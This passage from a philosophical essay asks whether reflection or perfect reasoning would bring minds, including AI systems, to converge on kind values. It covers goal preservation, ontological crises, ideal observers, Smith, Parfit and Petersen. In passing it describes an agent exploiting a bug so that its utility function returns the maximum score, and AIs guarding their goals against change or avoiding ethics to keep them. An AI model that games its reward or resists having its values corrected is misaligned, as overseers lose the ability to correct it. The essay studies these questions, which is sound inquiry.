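That change of subscript reverses the agent's behaviour. Suppose a mind can make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 100 staples if it switches to wanting staples. Keeping the goal is worth 100 by its present values, and switching is worth nothing. Both are worth 100 by the values it would hold at the time, and it could do better by switching to a goal that counts every outcome as perfect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it make its utility function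 always return the maximum score. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its altered self would no longer try to win at chess. They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which judges by its present utility function but doesn't realise that altering itself will affect what it does. It has no reason to avoid altering itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent which judges changes by its present values can do as well as possible without ever changing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this for realistic agents by proving that if such an agent starts with a best possible plan, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless by its original standard, even if it breaks ties at random.

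So whether a mind keeps its goals depends on how it judges the future, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will. This gives the convergence argument only limited support. The hedonistic agent does change its values, but to whatever is easiest to satisfy. Despite its name, it needn't feel anything when it reaches a maximum score. Everitt and colleagues point out that trying unfamiliar actions to learn about the world usually lowers expected utility in the meantime, so a realistic agent built to explore may rewrite itself to stop.

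Some philosophers deny that rationality requires a mind to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a mind which abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Before the change it hasn't failed yet, and afterward it no longer has the goal. A critic on LessWrong replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her wish to finish it. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up something she needs to get one.

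The critic seems right about anyone who really wants the wall to be blue. The case is less clear for someone who merely intends to paint it blue for as long as the intention lasts, and much of the disagreement is about which of these counts as having a goal. In the same discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and argues only that rationality doesn't forbid dropping it. The disagreement matters fairly little for convergence, because a mind that may drop its goal still has no reason to take up kindness instead.

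### When minds do change their final values

Sometimes changing a goal is the best way to serve it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to ecosystem preservation. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser agrees to change its goal. Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under a newer one, which its proponents developed partly so that a mind could make itself immune to blackmail.

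Bostrom thinks a mind may make keeping its promises a final value so that other minds that can inspect its goals will trust it. An unkind mind might make itself sincerely kind for the same reason, though how often this would happen depends on what other minds demand and whether they can enforce it. Bostrom also thinks a mind may delete some of its values if storing them takes more resources than they are worth. Such a mind might delete the trace kindness that Christiano described if that kindness hardly ever affected a decision.

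A mind with inconsistent values can't keep them all. Suppose a woman wants never to cause an animal pain, to keep eating her grandmother's lamb stew, and to live by her principles. She will have to give something up, but consistency doesn't determine what. She could stop eating the stew, decide that animals matter less than she thought, or care less about living by her principles.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss conflicts like this in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It supplement. They allow that wiser and more intelligent people may tend to resolve a conflict between spite and harmony in favour of harmony, but only if they already feel drawn to harmony. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just be more dangerous. An AI might have conflicts between stranger drives, such as a drive to encourage people's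 delusions and a drive to invent facts, and it would settle them using other drives that might be just as strange.

A mind may also change its values because it has preferences about its own preferences. Bostrom's example is a mind whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. He also mentions people who don't especially like children but decide to have one because they expect to love the child once it arrives. Changing its values would serve such a mind's present goals, so goal preservation doesn't prevent the change. The basin of attraction of kindness can therefore include minds that aren't yet kind but wish they were.

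Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this extends far. They argue that a mind that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about caring about it either. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they add that reflection could remove good values as well as create them. For instance, curiosity is a rough substitute for calculating what information is worth, but humans have come to value it for its own sake. An AI that felt curious but didn't value curiosity might decide on reflection that it no longer needed it, and replace it with the calculation.

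They compare an AI's position with our own towards evolution. Natural selection shaped us to spread our genes, and we know this, yet few men spend all their free time at sperm banks. When we improve ourselves, we use our own sense of what is ugly or beautiful in us. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would likewise see that wanting them leads to more of them, and would find nothing to correct. It would have reason to correct false beliefs, though, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. This explains why a mind might become extremely good at science while its values stayed the same.

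Science can also disturb values by changing the concepts a mind uses to state them. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it then has no obvious way to tell which outcomes it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the list of things that a model of the world contains.

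Gillis argues that humans survive such crises because our values are loose. Many slightly different versions of a person, such as the hungry one, the rested one and the one who has just talked to a friend, each work on the new idea and later merge into someone whose values have shifted a little. If only minds like this can cope, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A paperclip maximiser would then have drifted to some other goal before it became clever enough to be dangerous.

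De Blanc's own work suggests that an agent could also cope by translating its old goal into its new concepts as faithfully as possible. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and learns that the corridor has five positions, not four as it had thought. He searched for a mapping between the agent's old and new models that lets each predict the other's behaviour as well as possible. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two nearest old ones. Under this mapping, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc says his method is improvised and would take too much computation for large models. Still, the result casts doubt on Gillis's "only", at least when the new model closely resembles the old one.

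A mind that is open to new concepts could lose its kind values as well as its unkind ones. For example, if minds can copy themselves, merge and split, a kind mind has to decide how many beings there are to be kind to, and whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies harms anyone. It might reach answers that its earlier self would have found monstrous.

Finally, minds can change because they fail to control themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares describe drug addiction as a spiral of changes that reinforce one another, and some people never become willing or able to turn back. Smaller changes happen all the time. Someone who drives to the same supermarket a hundred times may grow attached to the route and miss it after moving away, because they have come to value it slightly for its own sake. People have also gone from indifference about slavery to thinking that it matters, and some have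 changed their principles after seeing a film. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human values change in ways that the simple theory of goal preservation doesn't describe.

I think these cases make it likely that untidy minds like ours would adopt some new final values if they explored for long enough. A mind with one clearly defined goal and good control over itself might never do so. But the cases don't all lead to the same values. A mind may adopt a new value because someone threatened it, because its old concepts stopped working, or because it repeated an action, such as driving to the shops, too often, and none of these usually leads to kindness.

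### One end point, several, many or none

Häggström, who credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, treats a mind's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can stop. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost every goal is a stopping place. If there is a single objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, there is only one stopping place. There could also be a number in between, in which case a mind's starting goal determines which one it reaches. Or there could be none, because minds keep changing their goals forever.

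Three examples with invented numbers make these possibilities more precise. Each treats reflection as a rule that determines a mind's next values from its present ones.

Suppose first that each round of reflection halves the distance between any two minds. Two minds that start one unit apart are half a unit apart after one round and less than a thousandth of a unit apart after ten. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction, and it has exactly one resting point (given a space without gaps), which every mind approaches wherever it starts. This global convergence requires reflection to bring *every* pair of minds closer, including a saint and a paperclip maximiser. The rule alone doesn't guarantee that the values at the resting point are kind. If values lie on a line, the rule *x* → (*x* + *c*)/2 brings every mind to *c*, whatever value *c* stands for. Perfect goal preservation corresponds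 to the rule *x* → *x*, under which no two minds get closer and every point is a resting point.

For the second illustration, let +1 stand for complete kindness and −1 for complete indifference, and let reflection follow the rule

*x* → *x* + 0.5*x*(1 − *x*²).

A mind that starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.15, then 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and after eight rounds it is within two thousandths of +1. A mind that starts at −0.1 moves by the same steps in the other direction and ends at −1. Starting points between 0 and +1 are in the basin of attraction of kindness, and those between −1 and 0 are in the basin of indifference. A mind at exactly zero stays there, but the slightest push sends it toward +1 or −1.

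Under this rule, each mind settles and ends up agreeing with the others that started on its side of zero, so convergence is local but not global. Someone who studied only minds that started above zero would see them all become kinder and might conclude that reflection makes minds kind. Two minds that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are almost indistinguishable at first but end up as far apart as the scale allows. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect slight early differences between self-modifying minds to lead to "vastly different endpoints".

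The third illustration adds chance. A mind wanders from one set of values to another. At each step it has a 1 per cent chance of settling permanently on kindness, a 4 per cent chance of settling permanently on something else, and a 95 per cent chance of wandering on. It will almost certainly settle eventually, after 20 steps on average. The probability that it settles on kindness is

0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.95² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

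So a mind of this type ends up kind 20 per cent of the time, although every such mind follows the same rule from the same starting point.

An absorbing state is a set of values that a mind never gives up once it holds them. The convergence argument is strongest if kindness is the only absorbing state. If the mind then had a 1 per cent chance of settling on kindness at each step, the probability that it had done so would pass 99 per cent after 459 steps and keep rising towards certainty. It wouldn't matter how rare kindness was among possible values, as long as the chance of reaching it at each step stayed above some fixed level greater than zero.

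But if kind minds can change too, a mind can visit every set of values without staying at the kind ones. Suppose that at each step, a mind that isn't kind has a 1 per cent chance of becoming kind, and a kind mind has a 10 per cent chance of no longer being kind. Such a mind will keep becoming kind again for as long as it exists, but in the long run it will be kind only about 9 per cent of the time.

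A defender of convergence therefore has to explain why a mind would keep kind values when it wouldn't keep others. Perhaps kind values are correct and a reasoning mind can tell that they are, or perhaps other minds protect kind minds and wear down the rest. Neither goal preservation nor openness to new values is enough, because goal preservation would make a paperclip maximiser keep its goal just as firmly, and openness would lead minds to abandon kindness as readily as they adopted it.

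There are far too many possible sets of values for any mind to try them all. A real mind would examine only a tiny sample, so where it started and the order in which it encountered values could matter a great deal.

In the second illustration, the same experience can leave a mind with opposite values depending on when it happens, even if the mind reflects at length either way. The mind starts at −0.1, and the experience, such as a friendship with someone it had thought beneath its notice, moves it 0.2 towards kindness. If the friendship comes before it reflects, the mind moves to 0.1 and reflection takes it to +1. If the friendship comes after eight rounds of reflection, the mind moves from about −1 to about −0.8, and further reflection takes it back to −1. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were five,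 six or seven. These people tend to say that if something had stopped them having the thought that day, it might not have come two days later or might not have had the same effect.

### Which reflection counts?

The illustrations each assume one fixed rule for reflection, but there are many ways to reflect. Anyone who defines real values as the values a mind would have after ideal reflection has to say which way is ideal. The choice hardly matters for a paperclip maximiser, because we can give it more facts and better reasoning without changing its goal. Humans have no separate goal that we can hold fixed in this way. Our impulses, loyalties, principles and regrets conflict, and idealisation is supposed to make them coherent. We can't choose the right procedure by checking which one preserves our real values, because on this theory our real values are whatever the right procedure produces.

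A mind that knows everything can't have overlooked a fact, but acquiring that knowledge could change what it values, so requiring full information may not be neutral. Knowing everything presumably includes knowing what heroin feels like. Suppose a woman tries heroin only to complete her knowledge and comes out wanting it more than anything else, without having acquired any false beliefs. We could say that she has discovered how good heroin is, or that heroin has damaged her ability to judge. If nothing is valuable apart from what idealised minds want, no independent fact about heroin's value can settle the question, and we have to decide whether taking it was part of ideal reflection.

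Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. A man may know everything relevant about whether to give a job to his brother or to a better-qualified stranger, and still be torn between loyalty and fairness. If those facts don't settle how much each should count, it is hard to see why learning every other fact would. Requiring an ideal judge to be calm, imaginative or empathetic as well would favour some values over others. Requiring empathy, in particular, comes close to assuming that the judge will end up valuing kindness.

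Another option is to let each person's present attitudes determine how that person should reflect. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and some have attitudes that look like mistakes. A man who grew up in a strict sect may sincerely want never to read its critics. If his own wishes settle the matter, he can't be wrong to avoid those critics. We may reply that he would choose differently if he had reflected properly, but that relies on an account of proper reflection that we don't yet have.

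Requiring a procedure to approve of itself doesn't help, since bad procedures can pass that test. A cult that is good at brainwashing will leave its recruits grateful for it. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If someone proposes that your real values are the ones you would reach after a thousand years of careful thought, you can ask why not ten thousand, and whether you would still trust the first thousand years of thought after nine thousand more.

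Despite these difficulties, some ways of reflecting still seem better than others. A man who realises that he despises a colleague only because his father despised people with that accent will usually be glad to lose the feeling, and most of us would say that he has improved. People constantly make judgements like this without first settling on a theory of ideal reflection. Some cases can also be clear when the boundary is vague. Some men are certainly bald, for example, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Perhaps a hundred reasonable ways of reflecting would give you somewhat different sets of values, but none would have you spend your life collecting lint. You would then have good reason not to spend it that way, even though no single way of reflecting was the correct one.

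I think this reply is right about people, and it gives some support to partial convergence among them. If most reasonable ways of reflecting led most humans to care more about others, we could fairly say that human reflection tends towards kindness, even if the details varied. But we recognise the man's change as an improvement because we share much of his outlook, including a dislike of baseless contempt. A mind with other standards could count different changes as improvements. A mind that already has firm values also risks much more from long, open-ended reflection than one that is unsure what to value, because it might lose something it cares about by following a procedure it has no special reason to trust.

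*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a possibility that would make the choice of procedure less arbitrary. Wei Dai suggests that there may be no facts about what everyone should value, but still be facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences, perhaps including the right way to handle an ontological crisis. He finds this plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. Even so, two minds that began with different emotions and drives could both follow the correct procedure perfectly and end up with different values.

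## Would perfect reasoning bring every mind to the same values?

Rationalists about value hold that reasoning can show a mind what is worth wanting, and that a mind that reasoned perfectly would come to want it. If they are right, minds that reflect in different ways may still reach the same values, just as mathematicians who approach a problem from different directions reach the same answer if none of them makes a mistake.

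The classic reason to doubt that perfect reasoning would bring every mind to the same values is the Humean view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. A man with that preference might be right about every fact and make no errors of logic, in which case better reasoning would not change what he wants. A rationalist therefore has to show why any well-informed and consistent mind must come to care about others.

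### Would ideal judges agree?

In his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all, including what the act feels like to everyone it affects. The observer is also consistent, calm and otherwise normal, and has no special interest in particular people. If two brothers quarrel over an inheritance, the observer knows what each stands to lose and is no fonder of one than the other.

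But a mind can have no favourites because it cares about nobody. If Firth's observer approves of relieving pain, that is probably because it is "otherwise normal" and so has something like ordinary human sympathy. An observer with the normal feelings of another species might approve of different things. Even if all ideal observers agreed, an actual mind could work out exactly what they would approve of and have no wish to do it. Firth's theory is about what moral words mean and doesn't predict what capable minds will want.

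Michael Smith hoped to show that rational minds would agree on values without first requiring them to be impartial. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the puzzle behind Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. People think that moral claims are objective and that these claims move them to act, but what moves people seems to depend on their desires, which differ. Smith answered that you have reason to do whatever you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, and that all fully rational agents would want the same things.

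Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains what Smith meant by "fully rational". The agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief and deliberates correctly. Smith took these conditions from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He added that the agent must not be suffering from something like depression and must want its desires to be coherent and justified, but he did not list kindness as a condition.

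In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that his claim covered every possible agent. Suppose everyone alive wanted only to maximize the pleasure in the world. They would all agree, but only by luck, because there could have been people who wanted something else just as consistently.

He expected argument to produce the agreement. People test general principles against particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a method called reflective equilibrium. If people are coherent, their desires change along with their beliefs about what is desirable. A woman who wants to feed the hungry children in her town may look for a principle behind this wish, find no good reason to stop at the town boundary, and start to care about hungry children elsewhere. But seeking more general, unified desires widened her concern only because she already thought that a child's hunger mattered.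 A man who wants nothing except to be rich has very unified desires, and he can accept the general principle that everyone should try to get rich.

That principle also shows why rational agents could agree in Smith's sense without being kind. Sobel explains that Smith counts two people as agreeing when each wants the same kind of thing for themselves. If all rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would agree in this sense but all be selfish.

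Sobel doubts that even this much agreement is likely. He borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to like cruelty. Differences in taste are the smaller difficulty, because someone who prefers beer can agree with someone who prefers wine that each should drink what they like. For full agreement, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and then share the same ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they one day stop caring about fashion, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste. It is hard to see which fact or rule of logic either group has missed.

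Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to lead people to agree. Sobel replies that much of the agreement in history arose from false beliefs, because potential objectors couldn't speak up, or because everyone involved already shared a moral vocabulary. Supporting Smith's claim would require cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree. The claim also concerns all possible agents, so we can't establish it from agreement among actual people, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

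Smith now accepts that his attempt to show that rational agents would agree was "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with coherent beliefs and desires. To say which of them reasoned badly, we would need to know which premises deserve belief. Smith can't define the right premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was trying to use agreement among ideal reasoners to show that such a truth exists.

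In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He supported this by arguing that the best versions of three rival theories lead to the same principles: Kant's theory, the theory that we should follow the rules that would make things go best, and the theory that we should follow the rules nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought that a consistent mind comes to care about others by recognising that agony is bad whoever feels it, which he considered a truth like those of arithmetic rather than a matter of taste.

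The people who developed those three theories already thought that others mattered, so agreement among them would tell us little about a mind that starts out indifferent to others. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree as they do in mathematics. Sobel notes that past agreement is therefore weaker evidence, since so much of it depended on religion.

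### From one's own agency to other people's

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that every reflective mind must value its own ability to act for reasons, and she tries to derive concern for others from this. If you feel like shouting at a colleague, you can step back from the impulse, so you need a reason to act on it or resist it. Korsgaard thinks such reasons come from how you see yourself, for example as a friend or a teacher. You could give up any one of these roles, but you need some such role because you are a being that acts for reasons. So if you think any of your reasons are good ones, you must value being that kind of being. Korsgaard calls this valuing your own humanity.

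So far, the argument concerns only you. To extend it to other people, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public in the way the meanings of words are. If a stranger calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise. You have to stop or decide to ignore him. She thinks you similarly have to take other people's reasons into account, so if your humanity gives you reasons, theirs gives you reasons too.

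The stranger's call shows that we can hardly help understanding what other people want from us, but we can understand their reasons without sharing them. A poker player knows why her opponent wants her to fold, yet that gives her no reason to fold. Similarly, a mind could value its own agency and see that you value yours without valuing your agency.

Peterson and Samuel (2021) observe that someone else's pain can strike us as an urgent reason to act without our first considering our own interests. They think that coming to see others this way gives us a new ability to evaluate things, which we need in order to step back from our desires and set our own ends. If they are right, any mind that can reflect on its values has already learned to take other people seriously.

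This is quite plausible for human beings, who learn to give reasons by talking to parents and friends. But other minds might acquire the ability in another way, and a mind that has the ability might not have to keep the concern, just as some people learn to speak from someone who loves them and still grow up to use language mainly for fraud.

Smith's new argument starts from what agents are. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite feeds on its host, so one that feeds well is a good parasite, whatever we think of parasites. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. The best possible agent would do what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were somewhat different.

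An agent's success is fragile because its later desires may conflict with its earlier ones and other agents may get in its way. On a Humean view, an agent that lives among others avoids their interference only if their desires happen to fit with its own, if it can dominate them, or if they can't reach it. Smith thinks agents would be more secure if each wanted every agent to be able to learn about the world and satisfy its desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone. He concludes that these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents have them. Their other desires can differ, so this convergence is more limited than the one he claimed in 1994.

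This would be a substantial form of kindness. Smith counts infants, kangaroos and perhaps some insects as agents, so it would seem to protect beings far weaker than the ideal agent. But enjoyment would matter only to the extent that agents want it.

However, an agent is secure because *other* agents don't want to interfere with it. A tyrant would be safest if everybody else were helpful and he weren't. Smith rules this out by looking for a single standard that all ideal agents meet together. But the tyrant may not care that he falls short of this standard, particularly if he is so powerful that his success isn't fragile. Smith compares his account only with an improved version of the Humean one, and leaves arguing that it is the best account of all for another occasion.

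### Two arguments about superintelligence

Some writers have applied rationalist ideas directly to machines. The Oxford University Press essay about superintelligences begins with a point that Humeans accept, that every rational agent wants knowledge because understanding the world helps with almost any goal. The search for knowledge might then lead all these agents to discover a cosmic purpose and adopt it.

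The essay offers this only as a possibility, and the Humean point doesn't support the second half of it. A mind that wants knowledge as a means will use whatever it learns to pursue the goals it already has. If it discovered that the universe had a purpose, it might treat that purpose as just another fact to plan around. The essay also doesn't explain how knowledge would lead to concern for others.

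The essay raises a problem for people who want to build kind machines. To look after us reliably, a machine would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can hurt. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents, whatever those values are. A narrow machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals might not be rational in this sense, so its values might never converge with those of other agents. Trying to make a machine friendly could therefore expose it to reasons for disregarding us, and leave us worse off than if nobody had tried.

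Petersen (2016) gives a much more detailed argument in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He begins with the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is less simple than it sounds. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or exists only in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether anything counts if it can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Nobody could program in answers to every such question beforehand, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

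Petersen admits that this looks impossible, for a reason he calls Hume's dilemma. As in Häggström's reply to Lindenfors, a machine that drops its final goal for a worthier one must have been following some deeper standard. If it changes the goal without one, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people seem to do something like this all the time. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think both that his values have changed and that he has improved. Petersen suggests that reasoning can fill in a vague goal by making it fit with the mind's other goals and its beliefs. On his view, coherence gives enough guidance for this reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

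Petersen next argues that a coherent mind has to fit its plans together over time. He uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In a 2009 paper, Sharon Street imagined the life of such a person, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan. Petersen thinks Hortense is so divided that she hardly counts as one person.

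A machine's future self may be hard to pick out, because software can copy itself, split and merge. Petersen argues that such a machine would see no important difference between a future self that carries on its goals and a separate descendant that does so, and he calls them all its successors. The machine is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so it can learn about its goal by considering what they were trying to achieve. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, which suggests that the machine should make useful ones.

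The machine's designers may have been wicked, but they inherited goals from other people. While the machine is still working out its goal, it can't determine exactly where its line of inheritance stops and somebody else's begins. So it will look for the goal that best fits the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' goals to everyone's. Even if no sharp boundary separates the machine's goals from other people's, some goals can still clearly fall outside its own. Petersen takes the idea of a line of inheritance from Bostrom, who suggests that its values unite such a line. If so, a sworn enemy's goals would lie well outside the machine's own. The machine could also learn from other people's goals without giving them weight, just as a lawyer may study what legislators meant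 by a tax law in order to find a way around it.

Petersen gives "about a 30% chance" that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. A chain of six steps would have roughly this chance of holding if each step had an 82% chance of being true, given the ones before it. He also acknowledges a large gap in his argument. It wouldn't apply if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the range of sizes, because the machine wouldn't have to learn its goal.

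### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) answers Korsgaard with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. This Caligula is thoroughly coherent, makes excellent plans, and knows all the relevant facts, including how much pain his victims feel. Street accepts that such a person is possible. On her view, what you have reason to do depends on what you happen to value once your values are coherent, so this Caligula would have reason to torture people.

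Bernard Williams explained why argument might have no effect on someone. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from motives you already have. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, Williams doesn't think it's true that he has a reason to, even if his family says he does.

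Williams included imagination in deliberation, but vividly imagining what his victims go through might not make Caligula stop. Smith interprets the imagination requirement as one of coherence. If imagining something pleases you because of what it is like in itself, you should be disposed to bring it about when you can. Caligula is pleased when he imagines the torture, so on this interpretation, coherence gives him more reason to go ahead.

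Rationalists can reply that Caligula is irrational even though he is coherent. If agony is bad whoever feels it, a man who sees it as a reason for torture is missing something, as he would be if he thought seven was even. This may be correct, but it means that perfect reasoning includes the ability to recognise what matters, and we can no longer assume that a mind has this ability because it is good at physics and strategy. The rationalist would need to show that the two abilities go together, perhaps because one general talent for finding truths by thought alone leads to both mathematics and ethics. Nobody has shown this, though the example of Caligula can't rule it out.

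Another reply is that we can't fully imagine Caligula. Hortense sounded like a single person with one odd preference until Street filled in the details, and Caligula might also turn out not to be a coherent person when described in full. But Hortense is in conflict with herself, because the person whose pain she ignores on Monday is the person she will be on Tuesday. Caligula's victims will resist him too, but they are other people, so he can fight all of them without contradicting himself.

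Filling in the details can also make a strange person more coherent. Street describes a creature with an unusual evolutionary history who changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays it feels pain but doesn't mind it. That creature could sensibly be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) rejects both of Street's readings of Parfit's example. Petersen accepts that Street's creature is coherent, but says that it simply wants to avoid distress, which pain doesn't cause it on Tuesdays. This is a good answer in the Tuesday case, but it is harder to find a similarly innocent description of someone who wants other people to suffer.

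A bolder reply is that the boundary between Caligula and his victims is not as deep as it looks. Parfit and Thomas Nagel both tried to extend our concern for our future selves to other people. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". If Parfit is right that it isn't, a selfish person may have less reason to care only about himself.

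But neither Gibbard's Caligula nor the paperclip maximiser is selfish. Caligula wants there to be suffering, and if he came to see the boundary between people as unimportant, he might make himself a victim too. The maximiser keeps itself running because that leads to more paperclips, and it would melt itself down if that produced more. Arguments that extend self-concern to other people have some force for minds that already care about their own welfare for its own sake, as nearly all humans do, but they don't apply to minds that lack this concern.

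On balance, a coherent Caligula seems possible. Perhaps no human being could fully imagine his outlook, but human feelings shape human imagination, so its limits tell us little about which minds are possible. An indifferent mind seems even easier to imagine, since it needs no delight in suffering. If such minds are possible, consistency and factual knowledge alone would not make every mind kind, and the rationalist's view would depend on there being moral truths that these minds can recognise.

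### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Even if all capable minds recognised the same moral truths, some might not act on them. Philosophers disagree about how moral beliefs relate to motives. Internalists hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes you at least somewhat less inclined to do it. Externalists hold that you could sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be just as willing to steal. Parfit distinguished having a reason to do something from being moved to do it.

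In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and they think it unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. The motivation must be a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, believing that this is best, lacks this motivation if she wouldn't change course on learning that something else was better.

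Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral realism would make this kind of convergence more likely, but far from certain. The correct moral view might strike most people as weird or even alien. If internalism is true, people who suspect that a moral belief would make them act against their own interests can avoid forming it, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they can accept the belief and carry on as before, as people do when they agree that they ought to give but don't. Similarly, a machine that wants to preserve its goals would have a reason not to study ethics if it predicted that doing so would make it care less about paperclips.

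*Should we expect moral convergence?* raises a further difficulty for realists. Higher intelligence on Earth developed in descendants of monkeys, but it could have developed in descendants of bees, lobsters or tigers. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the preferences we inherited were close enough to the correct ones for us to reach them, when those of other animals weren't. The draft also offers the reply that if moral truth attracts rational minds as strongly as mathematical truth does, their starting preferences may not matter.

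If moral truth is defined as whatever people who want to do the most good would agree on after ideal reflection, then realism implies a kind of convergence. But moral truths would then exist only if those people would in fact agree, and the definition gives no reason to expect that they would. Strong convergence seems unlikely, although people could still agree about a good deal. The definition also covers only people who already want to do good.

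If moral realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill see even less reason to expect agreement. They imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. The two would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If no fact makes one answer correct, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect the two to choose the same one. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

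They also offer a simple model of how reflection could drive people apart. Suppose two people start with the same view and each then wanders through the possible views at random. On average, the distance between them grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. People who agree today may agree partly because they have hardly started reflecting. But the model assumes that nothing pulls the two back together, which a rationalist would dispute.

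Some people hope that wealth will make up for weak motivation to do good. A person can enjoy only so many houses, so someone a million times richer might give nearly everything to good causes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but selfish wants can also grow without limit. Somebody might want more and more galaxies, or happy copies of themselves. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that return.

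In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value in expectation. He raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent because of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it a little after further analysis, to between 5 and 10 per cent. This figure is an average over all the ways the future might go, including those in which people disagree and strike bargains, so it is not the probability that minds will converge.

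The essay also concerns a much narrower target than kindness. It assumes that only a small range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so even small disagreements can lose much of it. The two utilitarians who can't agree about which experiences are best both care about other beings' happiness. Disagreements like theirs are strong evidence against the claim that all minds end up with the same values, but much weaker evidence against the claim that all minds end up with values that include some kindness. The doubts about motivation apply to both claims.

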